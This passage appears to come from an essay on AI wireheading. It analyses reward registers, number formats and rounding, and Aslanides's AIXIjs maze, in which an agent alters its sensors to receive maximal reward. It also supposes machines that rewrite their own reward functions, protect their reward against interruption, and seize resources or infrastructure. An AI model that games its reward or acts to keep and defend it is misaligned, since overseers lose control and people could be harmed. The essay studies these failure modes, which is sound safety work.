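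One enormous register would be hedonium if the intensity of pleasure depended on the size of the number it held. It would also be better than any population of minds, because 128 bits can hold a number up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ as a single register, but only 3.7 × 10¹⁹ in total when split into two equal registers. It is hard to believe that pleasure depends on the size of a number in this way. If the designers of the vacuum cleaner measured dust in milligrams instead of grams, every reward would be 1,000 times larger and would need about ten more bits, but nobody would expect the robot to be 1,000 times happier.

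The size of the number also depends on how the machine writes it. A 64-bit integer can reach about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Double precision, the standard 64-bit floating-point format, reaches about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ because it works like scientific notation, with some bits holding the digits and others the exponent. Adding one bit to the exponent roughly squares that maximum. An agent that cared only about the size of the number might therefore gain more by inventing a more compact notation than by taking over a planet's resources.

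The double-precision number format has a code for infinity, which takes up no more memory than zero. So filling the universe with memory makes sense only for an agent that wants ever larger finite numbers and can't find a shorter way to write them.

Heinisch notes that infinite utilities are impossible to compare under the standard treatment of infinity. One per cent of infinity is still infinity, so a plan with a 1 per cent chance of infinite reward has the same expected reward as a plan with a 99 per cent chance. One proposed remedy is to use Levi-Civita numbers, an extended number system that can rank infinite quantities of different sizes. In that system, 99 per cent of an infinite reward is worth more than 1 per cent of it, and computers can approximate the calculations.

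In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues for defining AI agents using only finite sets, which he says are adequate for agents in our finite universe and avoid the technical problems of infinite sets. If an agent's definition allows only finitely many rewards, one of them must be the largest. The agent then can't pursue ever larger rewards without end, as long as it keeps to that definition when it acquires more memory. Hibbard treats the value of extra computing resources as a separate problem, and proposes that an agent should judge it using a model of itself.

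### A larger number or a different quantity

Suppose the vacuum cleaner adds a ninth bit to its register and writes 256, which in binary is a 1 followed by eight 0s. If its software still reads only the last eight bits, the robot will receive a reward of 0. To benefit from the ninth bit, the robot also has to change the software that reads and compares rewards. But that software is part of what makes one reward count as better than another, so the robot may be replacing its reward with a different quantity instead of getting more of it.

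A program that gets one point for a useful action could rewrite its reward function to give itself 1,000,000 points instead. Yampolskiy calls this reward inflation, and he expects such a program eventually to do nothing except revise its points. But judged by the program's present scale, the change would bring no benefit.

The robot's behaviour therefore depends on what it has learned to want. If it wants the best score on its present scale, 255 is the maximum, so it has no reason to build a larger register. If it wants the largest possible number in the place where its reward appears, it has a reason to build one. Training doesn't determine which of these it wants, because its designers never enlarged the register and both goals fit everything it experienced. The robot could experiment by adding a bit to the register, but it would still have to decide whether the larger number was an improvement.

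Everitt and colleagues define a reward function as one that outputs a real number. Their hypothetical agent with wireless updates installs a version that always outputs the maximum. Since there is no largest real number, something else must set that maximum, such as the scale the agent's designers chose or the number format its computer uses. If the scale sets it, the agent can reach it without any extra memory.

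In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler describes a machine that is supposed to find as many prime numbers as possible and keeps a count of them. A machine that maximised only the count could raise it without testing any numbers. It might also try to enlarge its counter, whereas a machine that maximised the number of primes found would need a bigger counter only to keep its records. Even at a billion primes a second, the second machine would take about 585 years to fill a 64-bit counter and about 10²² years to fill a 128-bit one, while the first could fill either almost at once by faking its count.

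Limited processing also makes it harder for a machine to predict the effects of changing its reward. Yampolskiy imagines a machine that judges such changes with 99 per cent accuracy. Since a superintelligence would make trillions of decisions a second, he concludes that it would go wrong as soon as it was switched on. This seems exaggerated, because few of those decisions would concern changes to its reward, and it could spend years checking each one that did. But even a small chance of error is a good reason to leave its reward register alone if the machine already has the maximum reward on the scale it values.

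### The AIXIjs demonstration

Aslanides built a small maze in which an agent could wirehead. A dispenser provides ordinary reward, and one tile lets the agent alter its own sensors. After the agent visits that tile, every observation comes with a reward of 2⁵³ − 1, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. This is the largest "safe" integer in JavaScript, the language the software runs in, meaning that every whole number up to it can be stored exactly.

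At first the agent looks for the dispenser. It plans only six steps ahead, so the tile has no influence on its plans until it comes within that distance. The agent then gives up the search and goes straight to the tile. Afterwards, in Aslanides's words, "every action is bliss", and the agent loses interest in doing anything useful. (The bliss is a figure of speech, as nothing in the demonstration suggests that the agent feels anything.)

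Like the indestructible AIXI, the agent goes idle because nothing can take away its reward. It also has no way to enlarge its register or replace the maximum reward, which Aslanides set to JavaScript's largest safe integer. JavaScript stores ordinary numbers in double precision, so the same 64 bits could have held a reward about 10²⁹² times larger.

More computing power would have let the agent detect the tile sooner. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4,096 plans of six steps and about 17 million plans of twelve steps. If the agent had to check every plan, each extra step of foresight would need four times as much computing. Better planning algorithms can skip most of the plans, but a machine may still be able to use a lot of hardware. Hibbard gives the example of a chess machine that takes apart our infrastructure, and even our bodies, to enlarge its circuits and play better.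 Extra foresight would be useful to a wireheaded machine only if it helped to protect the machine's reward.

### Rounding errors and tied plans

The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* describes a hypothetical machine that raises its reward number in a loop. If the machine added 1 each time and stored the number in double precision, the number would stop rising at 2⁵³, because the next number the format can represent is 2⁵³ + 2 and the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back down to 2⁵³. At a million additions a second, the machine would reach this limit after about 285 years.

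An agent that kept its lifetime reward in such a total would see no benefit in surviving once the total stopped rising. This unintended ceiling would be easy to remove, because adding the rewards in pairs would make the total rise again. Many agents also add up only future rewards when they plan, so for them the problem appears only in extremely long plans.

Rounding can also hide the benefit of better defences. If p is again the chance per step of a permanent interruption, the machine's chance of surviving a step is 1 − p, which double precision rounds to exactly 1 once p is below about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A machine that reduced p from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻²⁰ would therefore store the same survival chance before and after, even though, with one-second steps, its expected survival time would rise from about 3 billion years to about 3 trillion.

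As before, the expected return without discounting is 1/p. If the software works out p by subtracting the stored survival chance from 1, it gets 0 in both cases, and dividing 1 by 0 in double precision gives infinity. The two levels of defence then appear equally good.

This is a weak safeguard against expansion. The software could avoid the mistake by storing p itself, since double precision can represent 10⁻²⁰. A machine's present calculations would show no gain from this change, but the machine might understand that those calculations involve rounding. People can likewise tell that one number is larger than another without writing either out. Once the machine corrected the error, the better defences would look worthwhile again.

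In another of Aslanides's experiments, rounding would help the agent. The agent starts with the simplest theory of where the dispenser is and keeps that theory until its probability falls to zero. The theory is wrong, but the dispenser gives a reward only 75 per cent of the time, so each step without reward cuts the theory's probability to a quarter of its previous value, but never to zero. The agent so waits on the wrong square for the whole run. Aslanides notes that in a long enough run the computer would round the probability to zero and the agent would move on. In double precision this should take about 540 steps.

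When every plan appears equally good, an agent's behaviour depends on its rule for breaking ties. Aslanides's agents choose at random. One of them, which valued only information about the dispenser's location, wandered aimlessly once it had found the dispenser. Choosing at random is harmless in a maze but may not be in a machine that controls factories and rockets. If one in ten of the machine's equally good plans involved launching self-copying probes, and it chose at random at each of 100 steps, it would have a 99.997 per cent chance of launching them at least once.

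A tie-breaking rule that favours doing nothing would be much safer. However, it would apply only while the plans were tied, and a machine that improved its arithmetic might calculate a difference between them.

### How large one mind should be

A pleasure-maximiser also has to decide how to divide its matter between minds. Very large minds are slow, because no signal can travel faster than light. Fast nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels about 450 kilometres in that time, so a mind wider than that would take longer than a human brain to send a signal from one side to the other.

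A signal would take about 100,000 years to cross a mind the size of the Milky Way. In 10 billion years, it could cross 100,000 times, as many times as a signal could cross a brain in two and a half minutes. If a moment of pleasure requires distant parts of a mind to exchange signals, a mind that large would have very few moments of pleasure.

Smaller minds would produce more total pleasure from the same matter, for two reasons. Halving a mind's width reduces its volume to an eighth, so the same matter makes eight times as many minds. Signals also cross each mind in half the time, so each can have twice as many moments in the same period. If every moment were equally pleasant and counted equally, the total would be 16 times as large. If pleasure were counted by how long it lasts instead, the total would be eight times as large. This rough calculation ignores the energy and cooling that faster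 minds would need, and it stops working when the minds become too small to feel that much pleasure.

One mind's pleasure may also have a maximum intensity. A mind with a fixed amount of hardware has only finitely many states, so if some are more pleasant than others, at least one is the most pleasant. Adding hardware creates more states, but it needn't create any that feel better. A hundred extra bits multiply the number of states by about 10³⁰, and it would be very surprising if they multiplied the greatest possible pleasure by the same amount.

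If no mind can feel a pleasure above 10, and five units of matter are enough to reach that level, a pleasure-maximiser with 100 units would make 20 minds with a total pleasure of 200 rather than one mind with a pleasure of 10. But if a mind's pleasure equalled the square of the number of units in it, one mind of 100 units would have a pleasure of 10,000, while 20 minds of five units each would have a total of only 500. Signal delay and a maximum intensity both favour small minds, although nobody knows how pleasure would vary with size.

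A reward-maximiser has no such reason to divide its matter among many minds, unless it counts copies of itself as itself. If its register is full, twenty more full registers add nothing to its reward. Signal delay could still give it a reason to build other minds as guards. A computer at the centre of a fortress one light-hour across would detect an attack at the edge half an hour late, and its orders would take another half hour to arrive. It would probably put local controllers near the edge, but it would choose them for speed and reliability, not for how happy they were.
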